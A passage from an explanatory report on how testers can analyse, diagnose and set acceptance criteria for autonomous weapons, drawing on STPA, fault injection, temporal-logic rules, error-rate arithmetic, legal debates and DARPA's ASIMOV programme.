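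The next step is a hazard analysis. One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Nancy Leveson's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a thesis Leveson supervised, applies a related accident-investigation method to the loss of the Tornado. Both methods treat safety as a problem of control. A controller, whether a person or a computer, issues commands based on its model of the thing it controls, and receives feedback about the results. In this theory, most accidents happen when the model stops matching reality. For instance, the Patriot crew's display showed a Tornado as an incoming missile.

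STPA has four steps, which a tester could apply to the loop in which the invented aircraft decides whether to release a missile.

**Step 1 is to define the losses and hazards.** Losses include civilian deaths, friendly troop deaths and mission failure. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss, such as a missile in flight towards a vehicle that the commander has not authorised as a target. The tester turns this hazard into the constraint that the aircraft must release missiles only at authorised targets.

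**The second step is to draw the control structure.** The operator sets the search area and can send an abort order. The planner commands the release mechanism and points a laser at the target to guide the missile. Feedback about the target passes from the camera through the classifier and the tracker to the world model, which the planner reads.

In **step 3**, the tester finds the unsafe commands by considering four ways each command could cause a hazard or a loss.

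| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The planner does not fire on an authorised tank that is about to attack friendly troops |
| It causes harm when given | The planner releases a missile at a bus |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The planner releases a missile before reading an abort order that has already arrived |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The planner turns the laser away before the missile arrives |

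**Step 4 is to explain how each unsafe command could occur.** For example, the system could fire a missile at a bus if a tank with a score of 0.92 drives behind a barn and the bus comes out on the other side a second and a half later. The tracker treats the bus as the same vehicle and, because of the workaround for flickering labels, gives it the tank's score. That score is above the threshold of 0.90, so the planner fires. No component has malfunctioned, and each would pass a test of its own requirement.

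The tester can now propose a tighter constraint, such as requiring the planner to use a score from a picture no more than half a second old, but that would bring back some of the flicker. A better design might keep the vehicle's past positions but require a fresh label after any gap. Uber made a comparable change after Tempe by retaining an object's positions even if its label changed. A general rule to keep or discard history would not prevent both accidents, because the software in the Tempe car discarded too much and the software in this scenario keeps too much.

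Analysts can use STPA before the aircraft is built, and it can reveal accidents in which every part works as intended. It does not estimate how likely those accidents are. The results also depend on the map and on the analysts' imagination. If the map leaves out the tracker's two-second memory, the analysts may never think of the scenario with the bus.

### Injecting faults

Testers introduce faults on purpose to check whether a suspected interaction can happen. They can delay a message, freeze a sensor reading, restart a computer or cut the radio link while the aircraft changes mode. They usually begin in simulation, then run the real flight computer with simulated sensors, and try the safer faults in flight. Moylan describes a setup of this kind for driverless cars, which runs as much of the real software and hardware as possible in a simulated world.

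For the barn scenario, the testers would vary the time the tank is hidden from 0 to 4 seconds and the delay in the tracker's messages from 0 to 1 second. If the aircraft fires on the bus only when the tank is hidden for less than two seconds, the tracker's memory is probably the cause. They can confirm this by switching the memory off and repeating the runs.

Tests need to include sequences of normal inputs as well as broken components. To expose the path prediction problem in Uber's Tempe car, a tester would have had to feed the prediction software a moving object whose label kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and other. This sequence is harmful even though each label is a normal input. Cutting off the car's lidar, its laser-based distance sensor, would not have exposed the problem, because the lidar was working when the crash happened.

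Fault injection can also test whether people get the right warnings. The ground crew checked the Tornado's transponder before the engines started, and it passed. The British investigators found that certain power failures might not trigger a warning in the cockpit. Cutting the power supply in a ground test could have revealed this. After the accident, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended modifying the installation so that every type of failure would trigger a warning, and checking each aircraft's transponder again after take-off.

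As with test conditions, there are too many combinations of faults to try them all, but testers can use the STPA scenarios to decide which to try first.

### Diagnosing perception, reasoning and selection

Sparrow and colleagues divide the software's work into perception, which turns sensor readings into objects; reasoning, which draws conclusions about those objects; and selection, which picks an action. To trace a failed run to one of these stages, testers need the software to log its internal states as it runs. In each cycle, the search aircraft would record the time of the picture, the classifier's scores, any changes to the world model, the actions the planner compared, and the command it sent.

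The tester then works forward through the log. If the camera's picture doesn't show the target, the fault is in the sensor or the viewing conditions. If the picture shows a tractor but the world model contains a tank, perception has failed. If the world model correctly contains a moving tractor but predicts that it will stand still, the fault is in the reasoning. If the software's record of the situation is complete and correct but its choice conflicts with the mission's priorities, the fault is a selection error. The tester can check the diagnosis by replaying the run with the suspect output corrected by hand.

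Finding the stage where an error arose does not show what caused it. A perception error could come from a coding mistake, an unsuitable algorithm or poor training data. The world model might also be incomplete rather than wrong. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that brakes badly on ice because its world model, though accurate, has no information about temperature.

Logs can be hard to interpret because a machine's world model may look nothing like a person's. Recording equipment also adds weight and uses space and power, all of which are limited on a small aircraft. Sparrow and colleagues also concede that some AI methods do not divide neatly into the three stages.

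In June 2018, while the Tempe investigation was still under way, they used news reports to suggest where the fault might lie. They described their suggestions as speculative. We can compare them with the NTSB's findings.

| Possible cause suggested in 2018 | What the NTSB found |
|---|---|
| Perception: the software took the woman for something harmless, such as a plastic bag | It mislabelled her, but as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object |
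| Perception: it misjudged where she was on the road | The report describes errors in her label and predicted path, and does not identify an error in her position as a cause |
| Reasoning: it predicted that she would be out of the way in time | It predicted that she would stand still or move along the next lane |
| Selection: it recognised the hazard but left the response to the operator because of false alarms | Largely correct, but only for the last 1.2 seconds |

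None of the suggestions included the loss of tracking history, through which the unstable labels led to the wrong predictions. Perception and reasoning each had weaknesses, and the rule connecting them made both worse. A tester who attributes every failure to a single stage could miss such a rule, so the log should also record what each stage receives from the previous one.

Uber simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. By then the company had changed the labelling, the path prediction and the emergency braking, so the simulation shows that the new version would have avoided this crash, but not how much each change contributed. To find out, Uber would have had to rerun the simulation with one change at a time.

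### Shortfalls to endure, trade off or fix

Once testers know why a system falls short, they must decide what to do about it. Sparrow and colleagues sort shortfalls into those that users must live with, those that engineers can reduce only by making something else worse, and those that engineers can fix without a trade-off. They illustrate all three with the Doppler radar example.

If the radar misses a fast vehicle, something is wrong with how the engineers built it, and they should be able to fix it.

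Detecting slow vehicles can mean accepting more false alarms. Suppose the radar ignores anything moving at less than 1 metre per second, and produces 40 false alarms an hour from branches in the wind. Raising the limit to 2 metres per second might cut the false alarms to 5, but the radar would then miss every tank moving at 1.5. Engineers can explain the options, but someone who understands the mission has to choose between them.

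Given the sensor and weight limits of a small aircraft, it may be impossible to design one that can pick out a parked vehicle against some backgrounds. The users then have to accept this limitation, perhaps by excluding parked targets from the operating envelope.

A weakness that is unavoidable under some conditions can be fixable under others. Uber accepted the one-second braking delay as necessary to reduce false alarms. After the crash, it removed the delay and limited its test cars to 25 miles per hour, down from 45. It reported no increase in false alarms at the lower speed. Radar interference with the Volvo's own brakes also turned out to be fixable, because Uber could change the frequency of its radars. Testers should therefore ask for evidence when a developer describes a weakness as unavoidable.

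### Interactions among several systems

Connecting several autonomous weapons adds interactions that testers cannot find by testing one weapon at a time. Moylan notes that human drivers tend to react differently to the same situation, while vehicles with the same software react alike. Sparrow and colleagues warn that a whole force could fail in the same way at once. Suppose each of ten search aircraft has a 5 percent chance of mistaking an unusual tractor for a tank. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten make the mistake would be about one in ten trillion. If they run the same classifier and have nearly the same view, the chance could be close to 5 percent, and requiring several aircraft to agree before an attack would add very little protection.

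Shared data can also make weak evidence look strong. For example, one aircraft might give a vehicle a score of 0.60, or odds of 1.5 to 1 that it is a tank, and send the score to a second aircraft. The second aircraft treats the score as independent evidence, combines it with its own and sends the result back. If the software multiplies the odds each time, counting the same sighting six times raises them to about 11 to 1, a score of 0.92. That is enough for an attack, although neither aircraft has learned anything new. Testers can look for this by injecting one false sighting and following it through every aircraft's log.

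Richard and colleagues observe that valid outputs from separate AI agents may conflict when a system combines them, and that it can be hard to trace the resulting behaviour to any one component. For example, two search aircraft might each leave a tank to the other because each has recorded that the other is closer. Richard and colleagues add that when agents delegate work to one another, the pace increases and people have less time to notice a failure before its effects spread.

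Missing connections can be as dangerous as faulty ones. The Defense Science Board found that people tended to assume that Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships routinely shared data in 2003, but the necessary links and software did not exist. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

In a more recent case, reported by Reuters in August 2025, two uncrewed boats from different manufacturers collided during a US Navy test off California. One boat stalled, and the other struck its side and vaulted over its deck. In a separate test weeks earlier, an uncrewed boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. Reuters had video of the collision, so there is little doubt about what happened. The explanation is less certain because it came from an unnamed source, who blamed software failures and human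 error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

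## Writing down which behaviours are acceptable

To decide whether a behaviour is a failure, testers need acceptance criteria, which are checkable statements of what the system must or must not do. They base these criteria on texts by lawyers, commanders and safety engineers, who mostly write for people and rely on them to fill in what the text leaves out.

The Department of Defense requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. Testing must also give confidence that the weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't do this, it must end the attack or request the operator's input before continuing.

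### Law, orders and safety rules

The law of war gives attackers three main duties: distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction means directing force only at military objects and combatants who can still fight, not at civilians or soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to go on. According to *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, an article in the journal *Ethik und Militär*, distinction also rules out indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. The law sets no error rate above which a weapon becomes indiscriminate, so if the search aircraft picks the wrong vehicle one time in 20, the tester cannot look up whether that is too often.

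Proportionality concerns civilian harm from attacks on lawful targets. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive" compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The treaty gives no unit for measuring harm or advantage, and the answer changes with the circumstances. The presence of three civilians beside a broken-down tank far behind the front may be reason enough not to attack it. If the same tank is about to shell a crowded field hospital, a commander might lawfully attack it.

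Even the definition of proportionality varies. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe it as using no more force than the military objective needs. A missile just large enough to destroy a tank would meet that definition, but could fail the treaty's if a family were standing next to the tank.

Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify a target, and cancelling an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. A second, lower pass over a vehicle that might be civilian is feasible for an aircraft with plenty of fuel and no one shooting at it, but may not be feasible under anti-aircraft fire.

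Rules of engagement set out when forces may start or continue fighting. Military lawyers help write them. The rules must comply with the law of war, though they are often stricter, and they can change from one mission to the next. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, note that some are classified, which makes it hard for a contractor to design a weapon that follows them. *Navigating the Minefield* (2025), a paper by a US Army War College fellow, recommends adapting existing rules of engagement to autonomous weapons.

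Commander's intent is a short statement of what the commander wants to achieve, such as keeping enemy armour from crossing a river. A soldier would infer from this that a lorry carrying bridge sections matters more than a tank with no way across. A search aircraft given only a list of tank models to look for would ignore the lorry.

Safety rules are the easiest to test because many already contain numbers. One such rule might be that no missile may arm within 500 metres of its launch point. But a rule that no missile may land within 500 metres of friendly troops would stop an aircraft from helping soldiers about to be overrun by enemy tanks.

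*Lifelong Testing of Smart Autonomous Systems* (Abbass, Harvey and Yaxley, 2018) describes this dependence on context and the effects of learning as fundamental challenges in testing such systems.

### Concepts that sensors cannot measure

Even after lawyers and commanders agree on a rule, its nouns and verbs have to correspond to something the aircraft can detect. Grimm, Hartzog and Smart (2017), in *An Education Model of Reasonable and Good-Faith Effort for Autonomous Systems*, proposed that buyers list every noun and verb they need, and that developers disclose how the machine will recognise or carry out each one. In their example of a robot that guards a factory, "person" becomes a person-shaped blob in an infrared camera, and "equipment" becomes an obstacle, other than a wall, that a laser detects at knee height. Writing this down exposes limits. The laser has trouble with tall, thin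 objects and in bright daylight, so the buyer has to rule those out or the developer has to add a sensor.

A similar list for the search aircraft might include these entries.

| Term in the order | What the aircraft could measure | A case where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | A classifier score of at least 0.90 | A heated decoy |
| Advancing | Movement towards friendly troops for 30 seconds | A tank retreating along a winding road |
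| Civilian | A person with no visible weapon | A soldier who has put down a rifle to eat |
| Surrendering | Raised arms, a white cloth, or a crew leaving its vehicle | A crew climbing out to repair a track |

"Surrendering" is the hardest of these to define. Additional Protocol I protects a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and no sensor measures intention. People infer it from posture, objects and circumstances. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island signalled their surrender to an American Pioneer drone, and the sailors watching its video understood. A classifier would need training pictures of surrender, which is rare and takes many forms. The image may also be too coarse to show a raised arm, which is narrower than a pixel if each pixel covers 25 centimetres of ground.

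Grimm and colleagues use "syntactic failure" for a mismatch between a concept and a sensor, and "semantic failure" for logic that does not express what people wanted even though each term works. Their guard robot would confront the same person repeatedly because nobody had included the verb "track". The search aircraft might attack a burning tank several times because nobody had defined "destroyed". They also describe testing failures, in which a necessary test is missing or invalid, and warning failures, in which nobody tells the users about an avoidable problem.

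### Prohibitions, thresholds and preferences

*A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) describes how an Australian team wrote criteria for Athena AI, a decision-support tool meant to improve compliance with the law of war. A former military legal officer supplied scenarios. The team then held workshops with philosophers, ethicists, lawyers and human-factors experts, which produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework. The team recorded each remaining risk in a matrix, with the action needed, the person responsible and the date, and reviewed the matrix at every project milestone.

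To turn such a framework into tests, writers can start with the prohibited behaviours. Abbass and colleagues call these prohibitions hard constraints, and a system that violates any of them is unfit for its purpose. Violating a soft constraint carries a penalty but does not disqualify the system. For example, a driverless car may exceed its comfortable turning rate in an emergency.

The next things to write down are the performance thresholds. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) uses pass-or-fail measures of performance, graded measures of effectiveness, and measures of suitability, which specify the conditions in which the results hold. For a driverless lorry, the performance measure for "stops at red lights" is whether it stops within a set number of metres of the light. Punctuality is a measure of effectiveness, calculated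 as the gap between the predicted and actual arrival times. A measure of suitability is that the tyres must be at 50 to 60 pounds per square inch.

The writers then rank their preferences among the behaviours that remain. For the search aircraft, the first few entries might be these.

| Kind of criterion | Example |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Releasing a missile outside the search area |
| Prohibited | Releasing a missile after receiving an abort order |
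| Threshold | Detecting at least 90 percent of uncovered tanks from 1,000 metres in daylight |
| First preference | Attacking from the direction that puts the fewest people at risk |
| Second preference | Saving fuel |

Finally, the rule writers check for gaps and conflicts. An aircraft's rules might cover a radio that works and a radio that fails during the search, but not one that fails during an attack. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes an automated way to find another kind of gap. A language model generates a situation that challenges a rule and a yes-or-no question about it, then uses the result to amend the rule. For the rule "never attack an ambulance", the situation might be an ambulance with a machine gun firing from its window. For a weapon, a military lawyer would have to approve the amendment.

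Logic can expose contradictions in a robot's orders. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots* project aims to check that mission orders for robots are precise and consistent before anyone sends them. But someone first has to translate the orders into a formal language. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) wrote that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that a tool could check.

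### One rule as a formula

Suppose the rules of engagement include "Do not attack while civilians are near the target." The tester has to define three terms. "Near" could mean within 150 metres of the aim point, a distance based on the missile's blast. "Attack" could mean the release of a missile. "Civilian" could mean anyone assigned a civilian role in the test plan, whether or not the aircraft has detected them. With these definitions, the rule becomes a measurable criterion that the aircraft must never release a missile while a civilian is within 150 metres of the aim point. A second criterion is that the aircraft must break off within two seconds if a civilian comes within that distance during an attack run, before release.

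Engineers can write both in temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things change over time. Let d be the distance in metres from the aim point to the nearest civilian.

G (release → d ≥ 150)

G ((attack run ∧ d < 150) → F[0,2] break off)

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if so, then", ∧ means "and", and F[0,2] means "at some moment in the next two seconds". A program can check each formula against the log of a run, entry by entry.

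The program can also calculate the margin by which a run passes or fails, which a simple pass/fail result doesn't show. For the first formula, it subtracts 150 from d at each release and keeps the lowest result. If the aircraft releases missiles with the nearest civilian at 410, 162 and 141 metres, the differences are 260, 12 and −9, so the run fails by 9 metres. Without the third release, it would have passed by only 12 metres.

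If d is the aircraft's estimate of the distance rather than the true distance, an aircraft that fails to see a crowd would pass. With the true distance, the aircraft fails, and the tester can use its log to find out whether perception or planning was at fault. Fisher and colleagues draw a similar distinction between a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit and one that speeds to avoid an accident.

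An aircraft that never attacks also satisfies both formulas. The tester therefore needs another criterion, for example that the aircraft releases a missile in at least 80 percent of runs in which an authorised tank stays in clear view for a minute with no civilian within 300 metres.

### When two rules conflict

Suppose the aircraft's laser-guided missile needs 12 seconds to reach a tank, and five seconds after release a minibus drives to within 150 metres of the tank. A rule to break off attacks near civilians would require the aircraft to turn the laser away. But a rule from the hazard analysis requires it to keep the laser on the target until impact, because an unguided missile could land anywhere, including on the minibus. The aircraft can't obey both rules for the last seven seconds. It could ask the operator, but the operator would have very little time to answer, and the radio link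 may be down.

Each rule is sensible on its own, but the two can conflict. A program can check for a conflict by searching for a trajectory that satisfies both rules when a missile is in flight and a civilian is close. If none exists, people have to decide which rule takes priority.

Designers can record which behaviours are acceptable in a rulebook, a format that Censi and colleagues (2019) introduced for driverless cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule gives a whole trajectory a score for how badly it violates that rule, with zero for no violation. The designers rank the rules by priority. The software compares two trajectories by their scores on the highest-priority rule, and uses a lower rule only to break a tie.

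Suppose engineers estimate the following results for the minibus case, and the rulebook puts civilian harm above everything else.

| Option | Expected civilian casualties | Probable result for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the laser on the tank | 0.8 | Destroyed |
| Turn the laser off | 1.1 | Survives |
| Move the laser to an empty field | 0.1 | Survives |

Under the rulebook, the weapon chooses the empty field. If the missile can't reach any empty ground, the weapon keeps the laser on the tank, even though this violates the rule about breaking off.

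Designers may leave some rules unranked when they cannot agree, and then some pairs of trajectories have no winner. Under a strict ranking, an option with 0.10 expected casualties beats one with 0.11, even if the second would save a platoon. To address this, designers can round the scores into bands so that tiny differences count as ties, but they then have to choose the bands.

Helou and colleagues (2021) tested a rulebook against human opinion in *The Reasonable Crowd*. They collected 92 traffic scenarios, each with several ways of driving through it, and asked people which of two drives they preferred. Models using only the drives' scores on 14 expert-written rules predicted these preferences with high accuracy. A rulebook in which experts had ranked the rules by hand, without using these data, did not perform much worse than the trained models and was easier to interpret. The answers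 also suggested that some rules were missing. A crowd's preferences would be weaker evidence about missile strikes, because most people have experience of ordinary driving but not of missile strikes.

SLEEC rules, named for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, handle conflicts between these norms by adding exceptions. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend et al., 2022) gives the example of a care robot that opens the curtains when its user asks. If the user is undressed, the robot leaves them closed, unless the user is also highly distressed, in which case it opens them. A rule for the minibus case could require the weapon to break off within two seconds when a civilian comes within 150 metres. If a missile is already in flight, the weapon would instead guide it to empty ground, or keep the laser on the target if no empty ground is within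 reach.

This format lets lawyers and ethicists read the rules while software checks them. Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, reported nine case studies in which mixed teams wrote 233 such requirements. Their tool found 62 problems. It looks for conflicts, redundant rules, rules so restrictive that they block the system's purpose, and sets of rules too weak to prevent a known harm. The systems included care robots and drones that look for tree disease, but no weapons. Such software can detect that two rules contradict each other, but it cannot determine whether 150 metres is the right distance.

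### Error rates where most vehicles are civilian

A precise, consistent criterion can still permit a terrible result. Suppose the search area contains 10 military targets and 1,000 civilian vehicles. The aircraft correctly identifies 99 percent of the targets and mistakes 1 percent of the civilian vehicles for targets. If it sees each vehicle once and attacks everything it labels a target, it will on average attack 9.9 targets and 10 civilian vehicles, so about half of its attacks will be on civilian vehicles.

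The general formula, with T targets, C civilian vehicles, detection rate p and false alarm rate f, is:

civilian share of attacks = Cf / (Tp + Cf)

| Targets | Civilian vehicles | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Civilian share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 91% |
| 100 | 100 | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 99% | 0.01% | 1% |

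Detecting every target barely improves the share of attacks that are made on real targets. That share also falls as the mission succeeds, because fewer targets remain among the same traffic. A weapon that meets its criterion on a battlefield with few civilians could fail badly near a town, so the criterion has to state the mix of vehicles as well as the error rates.

Overall accuracy is a particularly poor measure. The aircraft in the first row labels 99 percent of vehicles correctly, but so would a program that labelled every vehicle civilian and never attacked. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) sets a minimum overall classifier accuracy of 88 percent for a hypothetical engagement with no known civilians nearby. A commander could learn almost nothing from that figure alone about the risk to civilians on a busy road.

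Designers might require the classifier to identify a vehicle as a target on two separate looks before the aircraft attacks. If the errors were independent, the classifier would make the mistake twice for only one civilian vehicle in 10,000, and the civilian share of attacked vehicles would fall to about 1 percent. But a tractor whose front loader resembles a gun barrel may look like a tank both times. If the classifier repeats its error for half of the vehicles it first mistook for targets, the aircraft attacks five civilian vehicles and 9.8 targets, and the civilian share is still 34 percent.

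They could also raise the score needed for an attack. If that cut false alarms to 0.01 percent and detection to 60 percent, the aircraft would attack about one civilian vehicle in every ten such missions. But it would also leave four of the ten tanks undamaged each time, and those tanks might kill soldiers or civilians.

### Who sets the tolerated rate

Testers can calculate these trade-offs, but they have no special authority to choose among them, and developers have a commercial interest in a lenient limit. It makes sense for a senior official who answers to an elected government, such as the under secretary who oversees risk thresholds in the United States, to set a limit for the whole fleet. Commanders should then be able to tighten it for particular missions, because they know the traffic and the stakes.

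Meeting a ceiling would not make every attack lawful. A commander who knows that half of the next 20 attacks will probably hit civilian vehicles can't defend those hits as unforeseeable accidents.

A common proposal is to require the weapon to do at least as well as people. Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has long argued that machines could eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do, since they don't act from fear, anger or revenge. In a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team, about one in ten reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. If a machine would make fewer mistakes than the frightened young soldier who would otherwise do the job, refusing to use it could lead to more deaths.

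Comparing an autonomous weapon with people is hard because nobody has reliable error rates for people doing the same task in the same conditions. The result depends on whether the people are tired conscripts or a drone crew with a lawyer present. Machines also contribute to some of the errors in human records. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made the final decision, but based it on the computer's recommendation.

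A lower error rate can still mean more deaths if the weapon attacks more often. If human crews attack 100 vehicles and are wrong 2 percent of the time, they hit two civilian vehicles. A fleet of autonomous aircraft that is wrong 1 percent of the time but makes 1,000 attacks hits ten. The kinds of mistakes matter too, because an aircraft could match the human average while attacking school buses that no person would mistake for tanks. Human performance is therefore a useful minimum, provided the criteria also limit the total number of mistakes and prohibit particular ones.

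### Whether criteria can replace legal judgement

Critics object to writing legal judgement down for a machine at all. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, holds that the law's obligations fall on people, who cannot transfer them to a machine or computer program. On this view, an aircraft that passed every test would still not be making a proportionality assessment, because only a responsible person can make one.

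Academic critics have added practical and moral arguments. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, wrote that no known metric can objectively measure disproportionate suffering. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, compared the decision to kill with a court's decision, in which someone has to interpret the law for a particular case and consider the person's rights. Words such as "excessive" and "feasible" leave room for that interpretation, which a fixed number would remove.

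Arkin and colleagues reply that much of the law is already codified. They divide its principles into prohibitions, permissions and obligations, which engineers can write in deontic logic, a formal language for duties. Lawyers also write rules of engagement before a battle, so soldiers already act on other people's judgements. Militaries even use numerical thresholds, as in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American commanders needed approval from Washington for strikes they expected to kill about 30 or more civilians.

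That number was a threshold for commanders to ask someone more senior. It did not define how many deaths were excessive. Criteria for the search aircraft can work in the same way, without anyone having to teach the aircraft what "excessive" means. Before the mission, the commander decides that attacks on tanks in a certain valley are proportionate, assuming there are no civilians within 150 metres. The tester then checks whether the aircraft holds fire when that assumption is false.

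The arrangement works less well as time passes, because the commander's assessment can go out of date in ways no criterion covers. Refugees might camp 200 metres from the road, or the enemy might agree to a ceasefire. It also fails if the aircraft has to choose between two harms, as in the minibus case. So the critics have a good argument against leaving open-ended proportionality decisions to the aircraft, but a weaker one against testing whether it stays within limits people have set. Legal weapons reviews and international negotiations address whether such limits are enough.

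### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) is the largest attempt to quantify these judgements. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked for benchmarks that measure the ethical difficulty of a military scenario and a weapon's readiness to perform in it. It modelled its Autonomy Readiness Levels on the scales engineers use to rate a technology's maturity. The program was planned in two phases over 24 months and did not include plans to build weapons or issue a formal standard.

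DARPA judges the benchmarks on coverage, repeatability and compactness. Coverage is the fraction of scenarios and weapons that the benchmarks can evaluate, repeatability depends on how much the score changes when a scenario changes slightly, and compactness is the smallest number of dimensions that preserves 90 percent of the coverage. A benchmark could do well on all three and still reward the wrong behaviour, so DARPA also planned for an ethical, legal and social advisory group to review the results. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts in December. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

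Arkin's team, which includes staff of the contractor Lockheed Martin, scores legal compliance with a number. Zero means that the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means minimal compliance as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers show percentage improvements over that baseline. Optional letters record conduct beyond the legal minimum, such as accepting disadvantages to reduce civilian harm. In the team's example, an uncrewed aircraft finds an enemy convoy inside an authorised zone, with a nearby hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi on three different sides. The team plans to simulate many variants of the scene. The method applies legal judgement consistently but doesn't replace it, because a lawyer defines the baseline.

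CoVar (2024), another contractor, is representing scenarios and commanders' intent as knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked concepts that both people and software can read.

In Pentagon-funded work, Akay and colleagues at the University of New South Wales, which also holds an ASIMOV contract, studied how to combine ethical scores. They assumed that good measures of force protection and proportionality already existed and asked how much weight each should get. Their hypothetical weapon scored 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality in one scenario, and 8 and 10 in another. With weights of 0.54 and 0.46, the first scenario was the better place to use the weapon, scoring 9.94 against 8.92. A method that took an expert's expectations into account gave weights of 0.07 and 0.93, and the second scenario then scored higher, 9.86 against 4.77. The first scenario ranks higher only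 when the weight on force protection is above about 0.46.

They calculated the weights from how much each score varied across simulations. By their reasoning, casualties that are high in every scenario should get less weight because they help little in choosing between scenarios. This weighting may suit a search algorithm, but it would be a perverse way to decide whether a weapon is acceptable.

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes the most complete published test. DARPA funded the work, and the team includes staff from Kitware, which won a $3.9 million ASIMOV contract, and from Duality, a simulation company that is Kitware's partner in the programme (Duality AI, 2025). The team started from the Pentagon's five principles for AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They broke these down into 43 attributes, then 121 values, actions and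 behaviours, and finally 135 observables that a computer can extract from a simulation. For instance, one observable requires a drone to detect a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that show it.

Each observable has a difficulty from 0 to 100 that depends on conditions such as rain, fog and altitude. The easiest condition sets the rating, so a success in the thickest fog at midday is rated only 10, because midday light is easy. The score for a group of observables is the lowest difficulty among those the drone passed, and a separate confidence figure gives the share it passed. In the team's example, a drone passes observables with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80, and gets a score of 30 with 100 percent confidence. On its next run it fails the easiest one. Its score rises to 50 even though it did worse, and only the drop in confidence to about 67 percent shows the decline.

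Diller and colleagues ran a simulated search drone through 215 configurations. It classified civilians, enemies and other objects well and usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy conditions, a problem that an overall success rate would have hidden. The team concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present.

Experts had to do a lot of work to break the principles down, and simulation cannot measure some important things, such as whether a physical kill switch works. Users can also edit the tables that define difficulty, so two evaluators who agree on what a drone did could still give it different ratings.

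## Judging test runs that no written rule settles

Suppose the search aircraft finds a tank parked beside a farmhouse. It could attack at once, circle for a better view of the farmhouse door, or report the tank and search elsewhere. All three choices might satisfy every written criterion, but the tester still has to decide whether the aircraft's choice was acceptable. For that they need a test oracle, which is any means of determining whether an observed behaviour was right, such as a rule, a reference answer or a judge.

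Testers can check an autonomous weapon's perception against ground truth, but as Roske and colleagues noted, they have none for its decisions. They can't get it from experienced military leaders either, because two of them may choose different tactics in the same situation, as DARPA's *Developing Algorithms That Make Decisions Aligned With Human Experts* (2022) observes. Richard and colleagues call the difficulty of defining correct behaviour in such ambiguous cases the test oracle problem.

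### Judging the decision separately from its outcome

The result of the mission is an unreliable oracle because an aircraft can succeed by luck. *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives the example of a driverless car that avoids a pedestrian only because its planner, which has a random element, happened to pick a clear path. Similarly, if the search aircraft fired at the first warm vehicle it saw, and 70 percent of the vehicles in the test area were tanks, it would have a 34 percent chance of hitting a tank in all three of three runs.

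Porter and colleagues note that the best decision available, given the information and constraints at the time, can still lead to a failed mission. For example, an aircraft that waits for a clearer picture of a tank might lose sight of it when fog comes in.

Judges should assess each decision on the orders and sensor data the aircraft had when it acted, without knowing the result. People tend to rate the same decision more harshly if it turned out badly, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias. Results still matter across many runs. If the judges approve every attack and a tenth of the attacks hit civilian vehicles, testers have good reason to doubt the judges.

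### Grading the whole trajectory

Two test runs can both destroy the target tank and still deserve different verdicts. In one of them, the aircraft might have circled low over a hidden friendly patrol, giving away the patrol's position, and then pointed its laser at a school bus for six seconds before switching to the tank. Richard and colleagues warn that grading only the final result misses errors such as steps in the wrong order and irreversible side effects.

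To grade a trajectory, the tester splits the log into decision points and grades the choice at each one. The tester also needs measures of progress during the run. Porter and colleagues compare these to yards gained in American football, which are a better measure of a single play than the final score is. For the aircraft, the measures might include the area searched, the fuel left and the number of people it has put at risk.

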